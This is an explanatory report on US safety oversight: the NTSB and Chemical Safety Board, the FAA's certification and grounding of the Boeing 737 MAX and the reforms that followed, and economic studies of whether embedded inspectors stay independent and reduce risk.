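On 11 March, six weeks after the crash and long before it had settled on a cause, the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation that the FAA ban helicopters from part of the helicopter route near the airport whenever the runway concerned was in use. It had calculated that a helicopter at the highest altitude permitted on the route could pass within 75 feet of a jet descending to that runway. It had also found that helicopters and airliners near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October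 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

The FAA had already temporarily restricted helicopters in the days after the collision. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accepted the recommendation the day it was made, and on 14 March the FAA permanently closed that stretch, going further than the board had asked.

The main difference from East Palestine was that the same danger would return with the next helicopter, so a finding made after the accident could still prevent another one. The board also had recorded flight paths, which it could analyse without relying on anyone's account. The FAA had the legal power that the NTSB lacked, and a longer route for helicopters cost little compared with closing a runway. An urgent recommendation that required an expensive shutdown would have met more resistance.

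The 15,214 encounters were on record before the collision, and the FAA could have counted them at any time, but no one outside the agency looked at the data until after 67 people had died. In January 2026 the NTSB placed much of the blame on the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and failing to review it.

### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress applied the same design to chemical plants in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which created the Chemical Safety Board. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) already regulated the plants. Congress wanted an investigator that could examine their rules as well as the companies' conduct, so it barred every other agency and executive official from directing the board's work. The EPA and the Secretary of Labor, whose department includes OSHA, have 180 days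 to reply to the board's recommendations, twice as long as the Secretary of Transportation gets. The board began work only in 1998. It has a budget of about $14 million and a few dozen staff, so it examines only a small share of serious accidents.

The board has no power to give orders, but it has sometimes had a large effect. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers. That August, while still investigating, the board urged BP to set up an independent panel on safety at its US refineries. BP did so, with former Secretary of State James Baker as chair, and the panel's January 2007 report criticised the company's management of safety at all five refineries.

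The Chemical Safety Board's attempt to get a federal rule on combustible dust shows the limits of persuasion. In 2006 the board published a study that counted 281 dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005, which killed 119 people, and it recommended that OSHA write a standard to prevent them. In February 2008, before OSHA had begun, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. OSHA started work on a rule the following year and dropped it in 2017.

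The board has also had to go to court for evidence. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and killed 11 people, the rig's owner, Transocean, refused to comply fully with the board's subpoenas and argued that the board had no jurisdiction over the accident. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in 2014, and the board published its last volumes on the disaster in 2016.

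Other government agencies can also obstruct an investigation. After a fertiliser depot exploded in West, Texas, in April 2013, killing 15 people, the Chemical Safety Board's chairman complained that federal and state fire investigators looking into a possible crime had kept his staff away from important parts of the site for weeks and had disturbed the evidence. The NTSB is better placed in such disputes because its investigations have legal priority over those of other federal agencies, except where the Attorney General finds that a crime probably caused the accident. The Chemical Safety Board can refuse instructions from those agencies, but that does not give it access to a site.

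### Abolition by budget

President Trump proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board in every budget for fiscal years 2018 to 2021, and Congress funded it each time. He proposed closing it again for 2026. The White House argued that the board duplicated work the EPA and OSHA could do, and that agencies with the authority to issue regulations should do such studies.

Congress rejected this argument in 1990. It has some merit, because a recommendation from inside OSHA might reach the rule-writers sooner, and 27 years of studies by a separate board had not produced a dust standard. But OSHA would have been poorly placed to study why it had no dust standard. Closing the board would save about $14 million a year, less than the cost of one serious refinery fire.

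Congress again provided money for 2026, but in June the administration still wanted to close the board, which was investigating chemical disasters in West Virginia, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. On 26 May, the tank failure in Longview, Washington, had killed 11 people. Ludwig cited polling in which 82% of Trump's supporters wanted stronger federal protection from toxic pollution, but few voters have heard of the board.

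The board also has too few members to hold a vote. Its staff can still visit accidents and collect evidence, but the members have to approve final reports and recommendations. A president can therefore weaken the board by leaving its seats empty, without a vote in Congress. For now the board survives on annual funding, and the administration still proposes to close it.

### Who can dismiss the investigators?

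President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chair, in May 2025, and Christopher Hanson, a member and former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that June. Under the laws that created the two bodies, a president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Hanson said he was dismissed without cause, and Brown sued. The law on the Chemical Safety Board lists the same three grounds for removal.

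The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* removed most of the force of such clauses. The justices voted six to three to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on when it created independent commissions. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to remove officials who use his power, so that voters can hold him responsible for what they do. The decision covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026). The NRC is clearly such an agency.

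The NTSB has a somewhat better case. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Roberts as writing that the Federal Trade Commission "unquestionably exercises executive power". A board that can only investigate and recommend might argue that it does not clearly exercise such power. But the NTSB also issues subpoenas and hears appeals from pilots whom the FAA has penalised. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Roberts gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices without executive power. He did not mention accident investigators.

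On the same day that the Supreme Court allowed the president to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, it ruled in favor of a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In that separate and narrow ruling, the court held that the administration had dismissed her for cause without giving her the chance to argue her case, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The protection rests on the Fed's special position, and no safety agency has a comparable position.

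The ruling left the NTSB's other safeguards in place. The Senate must confirm its members, the Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations, and its factual reports go into a public file. A president who dislikes a finding can dismiss the members who voted for it but cannot easily remove the evidence from that file. The greater risk is that members who know they can be fired will leave a sentence about the FAA out of the report.

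Congress could probably protect an accident board's members more strongly by moving the board into the legislative branch, where it already has the GAO, its audit office. Roberts wrote that if Congress wants independent agencies "to assist it with its functions, it may do so", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* (2026). In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that officials appointed by Congress may gather and publish information, but held that they may not enforce the law. Congress therefore could not do the same for the NRC or the FAA, because they issue orders. After the move, the board would depend more heavily on the politicians who fund it, and it might find it harder to compel a reluctant company or federal agency to hand over evidence.

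## Why was the FAA among the last to ground the 737 MAX, and what have the reforms changed?

Unlike the accident boards, which can only make recommendations, the FAA can ground every airliner of one type with a single order. It also employs its own engineers and test pilots. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the agency had known for three months that the aircraft's design was too dangerous to leave uncorrected. It still didn't ground the aircraft until some 40 other countries had done so.

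### What the FAA knew about MCAS

In 2012 Boeing applied to certify the MAX as a new variant of the 737, a model that dates from the 1960s. The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which affected how its nose rose and fell in flight. To meet the stability rules, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down if it rose too steeply. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that MCAS used only one of the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the fuselage that measure the direction of the airflow. If that vane gave a false reading, MCAS would push down the nose of an aircraft that was climbing normally. When the pilots brought the nose back up, the software reset after five seconds and pushed again, for as long as the false reading lasted.

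Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On the Ethiopian flight, the sensor connected to MCAS showed the nose pointing about 75 degrees up, while the other sensor showed a normal climb.

The FAA first saw the full details of how MCAS worked in January 2019, nearly two years after it approved the aircraft. It had left much of the certification work to Boeing. Delegation, which lets a firm's own staff do checks for the regulator, has been part of American aviation since the 1920s. The FAA argues that delegation frees its engineers to concentrate on new and safety-critical features. The agency also has little choice, since about 1,350 people in its certification service oversee some 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that mainly oversees Boeing's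 airliners had about 40 staff in 2021. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme the FAA created in 2005, a unit inside the manufacturer certifies on the agency's behalf. Boeing employs the members of its unit, but they legally represent the FAA while doing this work.

The FAA's knowledge of MCAS went out of date in stages. In March 2016, two months after the first test flight, Boeing changed the software's design. Boeing's table of possible failures kept the earlier limits on the software's power, and the company did not redo its failure analysis, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). That same month, Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed; its training specialists had understood that the software would operate only far outside normal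 flight. In September 2016, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, which ran MCAS, to Boeing.

Boeing also apparently never told the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot considered the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance expects pilots to react to this kind of failure within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but told the committee that it could find no record of sharing the result.

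The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found that Boeing and the agency had followed the established certification process, but weaknesses in that process led the FAA to misunderstand MCAS. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the auditors thought the agency still had much to do. Federal prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and in January 2021 the company agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

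Boeing's ODA staff could have alerted the FAA, but they were under pressure. In a 2016 company survey, almost 40% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that the ODA staff were not independent enough of the company.

### The risk analysis of December 2018

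On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to teach pilots what to do if the aircraft kept pushing its own nose down. A draft of the order named the MCAS software, but the FAA deleted the reference. Most MAX pilots learned that MCAS existed from a message Boeing sent to airlines three days later.

The FAA then estimated how dangerous the aircraft was with this order in force, using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which calculates the risk from a fault in aircraft already in service. The agency uses the results to decide whether an aircraft is unsafe and what to do about it, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022).

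The FAA's analysis, dated 3 December 2018, assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated wrongly. It applied this rate to a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, and assumed that every crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 on board. On these assumptions, there would be about 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths. The expected death rate was 2.68 per million flight hours, about 27 times the FAA's limit of one per ten million. The agency concluded that Boeing had to redesign the software, and that the new pilot procedures would contain the risk until July 2019. Boeing agreed, and told the news site FlightGlobal that its own analysis had been consistent with the FAA's.

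Rough arithmetic shows why the agency might have accepted that delay. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 MAX aircraft flying for the eight months from December to July would accumulate about 230 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash would be a little over 2%. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had used similar reasoning about Davis-Besse, where a short delay also made a large yearly risk look small.

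The weak point was the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail. If one in ten failed, the chance of a crash before July would be more than 20%. The inspector general found in 2023 that the FAA lacked measurements of how pilots react to unusual failures, so it had little basis for choosing between these figures. In the one relevant test, run by Boeing, an experienced test pilot had reacted too slowly. The House committee's staff said the one-in-100 figure grossly overestimated how well crews would cope. They worked for the Democratic majority and wrote a severe report, but Boeing's test supports them on this point.

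The committee could not establish how far up the agency the analysis had gone. A review board in the Seattle office discussed it on 11 December. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two committee leaders as a "one-off". The FAA would not say which of its leaders had known of the analysis. It also declined to discuss it with the National Academies panel that Congress had asked to review the method, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

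Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, told Congress that after the Lion Air crash the agency had not really known the root cause. In later written answers, he said the FAA had known at the time that a faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down.

### Four days in March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on Sunday 10 March, six minutes after takeoff. Investigators had not yet read its flight recorders, so the authorities knew little except that two new MAXs had crashed shortly after takeoff in less than five months.

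On Monday 11 March, China grounded its MAX fleet. The FAA told foreign authorities that outside reports were comparing the crash with Lion Air's, but that it had no data from which to draw conclusions or take action. It also said that it expected to require design changes by April, so it was asking other countries to keep flying an aircraft it already planned to fix.

On Tuesday 12 March, Britain and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX. Britain's regulator said this was a precaution because it did not yet have enough information from the flight recorder. The FAA, which also lacked that information, let the MAX keep flying.

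Several engineers in the FAA's Seattle office disagreed with that decision and recommended grounding the MAX during the investigation because the two accidents looked alike to them, according to the inspector general's 2023 report, as covered by the NZ Herald. One engineer made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An official said the analysis suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. Under the December assumptions, the chance for the same fleet over the same period would have been less than 1%. On Tuesday the FAA finished a new formal risk analysis, which it later said supported the grounding.

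On Wednesday 13 March, Canada banned the MAX from its airspace, citing satellite tracking of the Ethiopian flight. Airliners broadcast their position and altitude, and satellites can pick up these signals far from any ground station, so analysts can reconstruct an aircraft's climb and descent without its flight recorders. Canadian officials said the track showed possible but unproven similarities with the Lion Air flight, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. They were using the same satellite data that the Americans had, according to ATW's *FAA grounds MAXs, cites new data and physical evidence*.

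Within hours the FAA reversed its position. The FAA's *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) cited new evidence from the crash site and "newly refined satellite data". Wreckage showed how the pilots or the software had set the aircraft's controls just after takeoff. Together with the flight track, this suggested that the two crashes might share a cause. The order, which President Trump announced, barred US airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in US territory. Boeing said it still had full confidence in the aircraft but recommended suspending the whole fleet to reassure the public.

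By the time the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, the European Union's regulator and at least 42 countries had already acted, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. Business Jet Traveler's *U.S. Grounds Remaining Boeing Max 8s and 9s* described the FAA as the last authority in the world still allowing the aircraft into its airspace.

### Was the FAA right to wait?

According to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, FAA officials told the inspector general that they had wanted more detailed data before deciding, and the agency's emails from those days support this. Some early information suggested that MCAS might not have played a part in the second crash. Sawt Beirut International's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* reported that officials were frustrated that foreign authorities were grounding the aircraft before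 they had data linking the accidents.

The FAA's caution had some merit. Two crashes of the same model can have different causes, so a regulator that grounds aircraft because the crashes look similar will sometimes be wrong. A grounding was also likely to be expensive and take more than a few days, and this one lasted 20 months.

The FAA was wrong to wait for proof that the two crashes had the same cause, because it had already found the MCAS design unacceptable on the evidence of the first. It had let the aircraft keep flying only because it estimated that pilots would nearly always cope if MCAS malfunctioned. On that estimate, the chance of another MCAS crash between early December and 10 March was only about 1%. So when a second MAX crashed, the FAA had good reason to doubt its estimate, even before anyone knew the cause. The FAA knew more about MCAS than foreign authorities did, but it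 acted later because it wanted evidence that the aircraft was dangerous before grounding it, while they wanted evidence that it was safe before letting it fly again.

The delay from Sunday to Wednesday probably exposed few people to danger. If the chance of a crash was 25% over 60 days, it was about 1.4% over three days, and less once most of the world's fleet was grounded. The December decision to let the MAX fly until July did far more harm, since 157 people died in a crash that March. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes.

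The inspector general found that the FAA had followed its usual process after the second crash but called that process outdated, according to CNN (2023). The agency had not updated its guidance for the process in more than ten years, and its engineers did not all receive the same training. HSToday reported that the FAA accepted the auditors' recommendations, which included documenting how it makes grounding decisions. The US nuclear regulator had also lacked specific guidance on when to shut a plant down.

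### Testing the repair

The FAA did more of the work itself this time in deciding when the MAX could fly again. It invited nine foreign aviation authorities and NASA to review how it had certified the flight controls, and joined regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union in testing pilots in simulators. New software and a cockpit warning of sensor failure addressed the cause of the crashes. The review also found inadequately shielded wiring that had played no part in either crash, and the FAA ordered airlines to reroute it.

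In December 2020 the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, and that at least one FAA pilot appeared to have gone along with it. The 2018 analysis had guessed at reaction times, so this was where the FAA most needed its own measurement.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Canada and the European Union did so two months later, and China had still not done so by mid-2021. Before the crashes, countries had generally accepted the FAA's certificates for American aircraft.

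### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020. Two years earlier, Congress had told the FAA to certify aircraft faster and make full use of delegation. The new act repealed those instructions and barred bonuses to FAA employees for meeting certification deadlines. Its main provisions cover what the FAA knows, who works on its behalf inside manufacturers, and who checks its conclusions.

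A manufacturer must now disclose to the FAA the details of systems whose failure could cause a disaster. These include how automated flight controls work, how they can fail, and any awkward handling that the manufacturer relies on software to correct. This requirement would have covered MCAS. The manufacturer must also report what it learns after certification. It can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to disclose, a small sum for Boeing, which had agreed to pay airlines $1.77 billion in compensation. People who knowingly make false statements for the manufacturer can be fined and lose any airline pilot's licence they hold.

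The FAA must also check at several points during certification whether a system is new or unusual enough to need closer study. Boeing changed MCAS in 2016, after completing its failure analysis, and nothing required the FAA to review the system again.

According to Elias, the FAA must review and validate the assumptions about how people will behave before it can delegate findings that a design meets the rules or assessments of a system's safety. Manufacturers must base their assumptions about pilots' reaction times on test data or other technical evidence, so the FAA can no longer accept a figure like four seconds just because it is customary. The FAA still largely depends on the company to run the tests, and Boeing's conduct in the 2020 simulator trials shows how a company might influence them.

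Since January 2022, the FAA has had 30 days to approve or reject each person a large manufacturer nominates for its ODA unit. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code forbids the agency to hand this decision back to the company. Candidates must be technically qualified and know the rules. The company can let a candidate start work provisionally while the FAA considers the application, but if the FAA rejects the candidate, the agency must review all the work that person did.

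Approval keeps out people who are unqualified or unsuitable. It does less to protect unit members from pressure, because the company still decides their pay and careers. The act therefore makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with their work. Interference means blatant behaviour such as threats or harassment, or giving people other duties that conflict with their certification work. The definition may not cover a manager who passes over an awkward engineer for promotion. Unit members must report interference to an office of the company, which investigates and then informs the FAA, so the agency's first account of the problem may come from the company that caused it.

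The act also lets members of a manufacturer's ODA unit talk to the FAA without going through company management. The FAA must assign its own specialists to advise the ODA units of large aircraft and engine manufacturers and to stay in regular contact with the units' members. Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid these conversations. An engineer worried about a sensor can now tell an FAA engineer without asking permission, and the FAA engineer can learn of a design change before it reaches the official paperwork. This only works if the advisers know enough about the subject to understand the engineer's concern.

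Congress authorised $27 million a year until 2023 for the FAA to hire and keep experts in areas such as software and human factors (how people use machines). It also barred FAA employees from supervising the oversight of a manufacturer that had employed them within the past year.

The act created a 24-member panel to examine how well manufacturers' ODA units worked. Its members came from the FAA, NASA, airlines, unions and manufacturers, along with two independent engineers, and this mix gave the panel knowledge of the industry. The panel could visit sites, read confidential records and interview employees, but only if a majority agreed that each step was necessary. A finding needed ten supporters and a recommendation needed 18, a threshold that favoured mild recommendations.

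The panel reported in February 2024, more than three years after the act. It made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA agreed with all of them, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

For each application to certify a wholly new airliner type, the FAA must also assemble a team of specialists from its own staff or other federal agencies, such as the Air Force and NASA. The team advises on novel features, and the FAA must answer its recommendations in writing. The rule would not have required such a team to review MCAS, because the FAA approved the MAX by amending the 737's existing type certificate rather than issuing a new one.

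The act told the FAA to improve its process for amended certificates and to consider whether a design should become too old to amend. The Transportation Department's special committee had concluded in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as a wholly new type would not have made it safer. The committee wanted closer study of how changed parts interact with the rest of the aircraft, which is where MCAS had gone wrong.

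The FAA Reauthorization Act of May 2024 mostly extended these measures. It requires the FAA to brief Congress twice a year until September 2028 on its approval of ODA members, including reasons for any rejections, and authorises $3 million a year for that work until 2028. ODA members must take yearly training in ethics, professionalism and reporting safety concerns, according to *Testimony Of FAA Before The U.S. House Of Representatives* (Baker, Mcintosh and Heibeck, 2025). The Act also required the FAA to review how it judges risk in factories that are speeding up production. In April 2025 the agency gave its inspectors new guidance on when a change in production pace should lead to extra audits.

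### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s the next day, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, without waiting for an explanation.

This was much faster than in 2019, but the decision was also easier. The missing panel was visible, the aircraft belonged to an American airline, and mechanics could inspect the same part on every other aircraft. The FAA did not need a model of how pilots behave, and it could ground one version while the other MAX aircraft kept flying. The episode suggests that the agency had become readier to act, but it leaves open how the FAA would handle another hidden software fault.

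Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. FAA staff had been issuing the final certificate for each new MAX themselves since 2019, and they missed the fault too. The bolts sit behind a cabin wall, where they are hard to see once the aircraft is finished.

The FAA therefore put more inspectors in Boeing's factory at Renton, near Seattle, and carried out a special audit, in which Boeing failed 33 of 89 production checks. FAA audits can find problems as minor as debris on the factory floor or as serious as untrained staff, unclear instructions and parts that do not match the approved design (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024). In February 2024 the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, told Boeing to produce a plan to correct its safety practices, which was due in late May.

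The FAA also capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and has since raised the limit to 47, according to Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* (2026). A cap costs the company money without stranding passengers, so the FAA could keep it in place for much longer than a grounding. It also gave Boeing a reason to improve that did not depend on another accident. A grounding would have been wrong because the FAA had found a pattern of bad work, not a particular fault to repair in the flying aircraft.

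### Returning the certificates to Boeing

Every new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing's ODA unit used to issue these certificates. The FAA took over issuing them for the MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. Boeing kept its ODA for other work, and the FAA renewed it for three years in May 2025.

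In September 2025 the FAA began a trial in which it and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. On 17 July 2026 the agency announced that Boeing could issue them for all aircraft of both models from 20 July. It explained that inspections over eight months had found comparable production faults whichever side issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). Administrator Bryan Bedford added that inspectors could now spend more time finding problems earlier in manufacturing.

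Alternating weeks made this a fairly good comparison because neither side could choose the easier aircraft. If Boeing's staff had been passing over defects, they should have reported fewer in their own weeks. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them, and people are usually more careful when observed. The trial also could not reveal defects that both sides missed, such as a problem with a bolt hidden behind a panel. The FAA's announcement gives no defect counts, so outsiders cannot tell how small a difference the trial could have detected.

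The door plug blowout supports Bedford's argument for moving inspectors to earlier stages of production, since a check at the end of the line did not catch that bolts were missing. But the argument holds only if the inspectors do move and the FAA keeps comparing its own findings with Boeing's. The agency says it will continue its inspections and audits.

Others are less sure that Boeing has changed. The inspector general warned in 2021 that even reformed ODA procedures might not protect the unit's members from pressure or identify the most serious risks. John Persinos, editor-in-chief of Aircraft Value Intelligence, wrote in Aviation Today that Boeing had made progress under its new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, but that it was unclear whether the company had overcome its problems. Boeing is also building the MAX faster than the first cap allowed, and the FAA recognises in its policy that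 changing the production rate can increase risk.

On 3 August 2026, two weeks after Boeing took back the certificates, the FAA approved the design of the MAX 7, the smallest version. The review took almost a decade, compared with about five years from application to approval for the first MAX. FAA (2026) lists the work its staff did or directly reviewed, including the flight controls, the safety assessments, the cockpit alerts and the assumptions about pilots. The agency required changes to the flight-control software and the alerts. It also required a redesigned engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the surrounding structure.

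The MAX 7 received an amended certificate, as the first MAX had, but this time the FAA did not leave the critical parts of the review to Boeing. This caused a long delay for Boeing and its customers. One year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, the largest version, it may no longer certify any new MAX that lacks safety improvements the agency has approved. Three years after the MAX 10 is certified, older aircraft must have them too, and no MAX may fly without them.

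## Do inspectors placed inside a firm stay independent, and do they reduce risk?

The FAA says it is moving its inspectors to earlier stages of Boeing's production, and the NRC keeps at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. Both agencies assume that an official who is close to the work learns more about it. Critics say the official also grows closer to the firm and ends up judging it as its managers do. Economists have tested parts of both claims, mostly on banks and polluting factories, because reactors and airliners have too few accidents for reliable statistics.

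### Closeness and distance

Capture can work through job prospects, since firms usually pay better than the government and like to hire people who know the rules. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) models such a job prospect as a financial option on the firm. The job is worth a lot if the firm prospers, but the regulator doesn't share the firm's losses if it fails, because they can stay in government. Options are also worth more when the outcome is uncertain, so the regulator has a reason to tolerate risk as well as to stay on good terms with the firm. The paper cites evidence that US federal employees accept lower pay in return for outside prospects, and that those prospects are associated with softer regulatory signals.

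The hope of a job in industry could also make regulators stricter, because being strict and well informed can impress future employers. One of the better tests of this is a 2014 study by Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues. It covers American banks that federal and state examiners inspect in turn, on a schedule fixed by law. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, but the study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

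Inspectors can also be captured without a job offer, by coming to share the firm's outlook. A resident inspector hears the managers' reasons every day and may come to agree with the staff that a slightly leaking valve is normal because it has always leaked. Legal independence does not prevent this and may make it worse. *A Regulator's Career Option* cites a laboratory experiment by Schram and Ule (2024) in which independence could entrench capture when the regulator's aims already matched those of the firm's owners.

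The argument for keeping inspectors close to a firm is that newcomers cannot interpret what they see. GAO's 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* drew on interviews with 21 resident inspectors, who generally said they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a plant. Some said that isolated defects they had noted early on later formed patterns that led them to deeper problems.

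The GAO reported that the NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem among its inspectors. Canada had kept two resident inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without making them move, and its regulator knew of no case of lost objectivity. This evidence is weak, because both agencies were assessing their own people, and the GAO called the NRC's methods of testing objectivity limited. Capture is also hard to detect from inspection reports, because a captured inspector's reports look like those from a well-run plant. Studying what firms do after they lose their supervisors is a better test of whether supervision matters.

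### The supervisors who would not move to Dallas

Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mostly for house purchases. In September 1983 the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The move was hasty and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Most of those who stayed were clerical staff, and the two remaining field agents had to cover almost 500 lenders across 550,000 square miles.

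Regulators normally send more people to riskier firms, so a simple comparison can make supervision look harmful. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment because the supervisors left for reasons unrelated to the lenders and the rules stayed the same. They compared federally chartered lenders in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move, and attributed the extra change in the district to the loss of supervision.

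Lenders in the district moved quickly into commercial property and land development, which Congress had recently opened to them. By the end of 1985, the share of their assets in these riskier investments was over seven percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The average American savings institution then had regulatory capital of about 3.5% of assets, so losing half of the extra investments would have wiped out its capital. Lenders in the district also grew 15% to 21% faster than those elsewhere.

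Meanwhile, the capital ratios these lenders reported rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points relative to other lenders, but the increase came from accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their ratios would have fallen by about one percentage point. A regulator relying on the lenders' own filings would have thought they were getting safer.

The main alternative explanation is the oil boom and bust, which hit Texas and Louisiana hard. So Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which had equally little oil but was in another district, and found the same jump in risk. Commercial banks in the affected states, which had other supervisors, showed no such change. The rise in risk also stopped when supervision returned. In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign, and staff went on to send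 more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

The effect on failures is less certain because it was inferred in two steps. The study estimated from lenders in other districts how much each type of risky asset raised the odds of failure, then applied those figures to the extra risk in this district. This gave an estimate of about 24 additional failures, costing the government's insurance fund about $5.4 billion. Failed lenders in the district were also about three times as likely as others to have been short of the required capital a year earlier. The published version of the study (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) likewise attributes part of the extra cost to delays in closing insolvent institutions.

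The supervisors in this case visited the lenders rather than being stationed there, so the study measures the value of having supervision at all. It also bears on capture, because the lenders owned the regional banks that employed the supervisors, a more obvious conflict of interest than any an NRC resident faces. Even these supervisors had been holding risk down, and it rose when they left. This suggests that a partly compromised supervisor can still be much better than none.

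More supervision also seems to help where there is already plenty. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser's *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares banks of similar size that get different amounts of attention because the Federal Reserve focuses on the largest banks in each of its districts. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans and had steadier results. They did not grow more slowly or earn less, as a critic of intrusive supervision might expect them to.

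### Does it matter who the inspector is?

The number of violations found at a nuclear plant depends on both the plant and the inspector. If a plant commits ten violations, an inspector who notices 80% of them will record eight, and one who notices 40% will record four, even though the plant's behavior is the same. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used more than 1,000 NRC inspections to separate the two effects. Because the inspections covered many combinations of inspectors and plants, a statistical model could estimate how prone each plant was to break the rules and how much each inspector missed. He studied how detection rates varied among inspectors and whether missed violations were related to abnormal occurrences, the NRC's term for serious safety events.

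Inspectors may also record less than they see. POGO cites a 1993 report by the NRC's Inspector General in which inspectors said they had been dissuaded from finding violations. If that was common, some plants had good records because the NRC dissuaded its own inspectors from finding problems.

Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen's *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* found that plants farther from the NRC's regional offices had more safety incidents and staff who were less well trained for emergencies, even though resident inspectors checked every plant daily. The 2025 version suggests this is because the NRC disproportionately assigns less experienced inspectors to distant plants. Doubling an inspector's experience raised the plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. Amore and colleagues estimate the benefit at about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across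 the industry.

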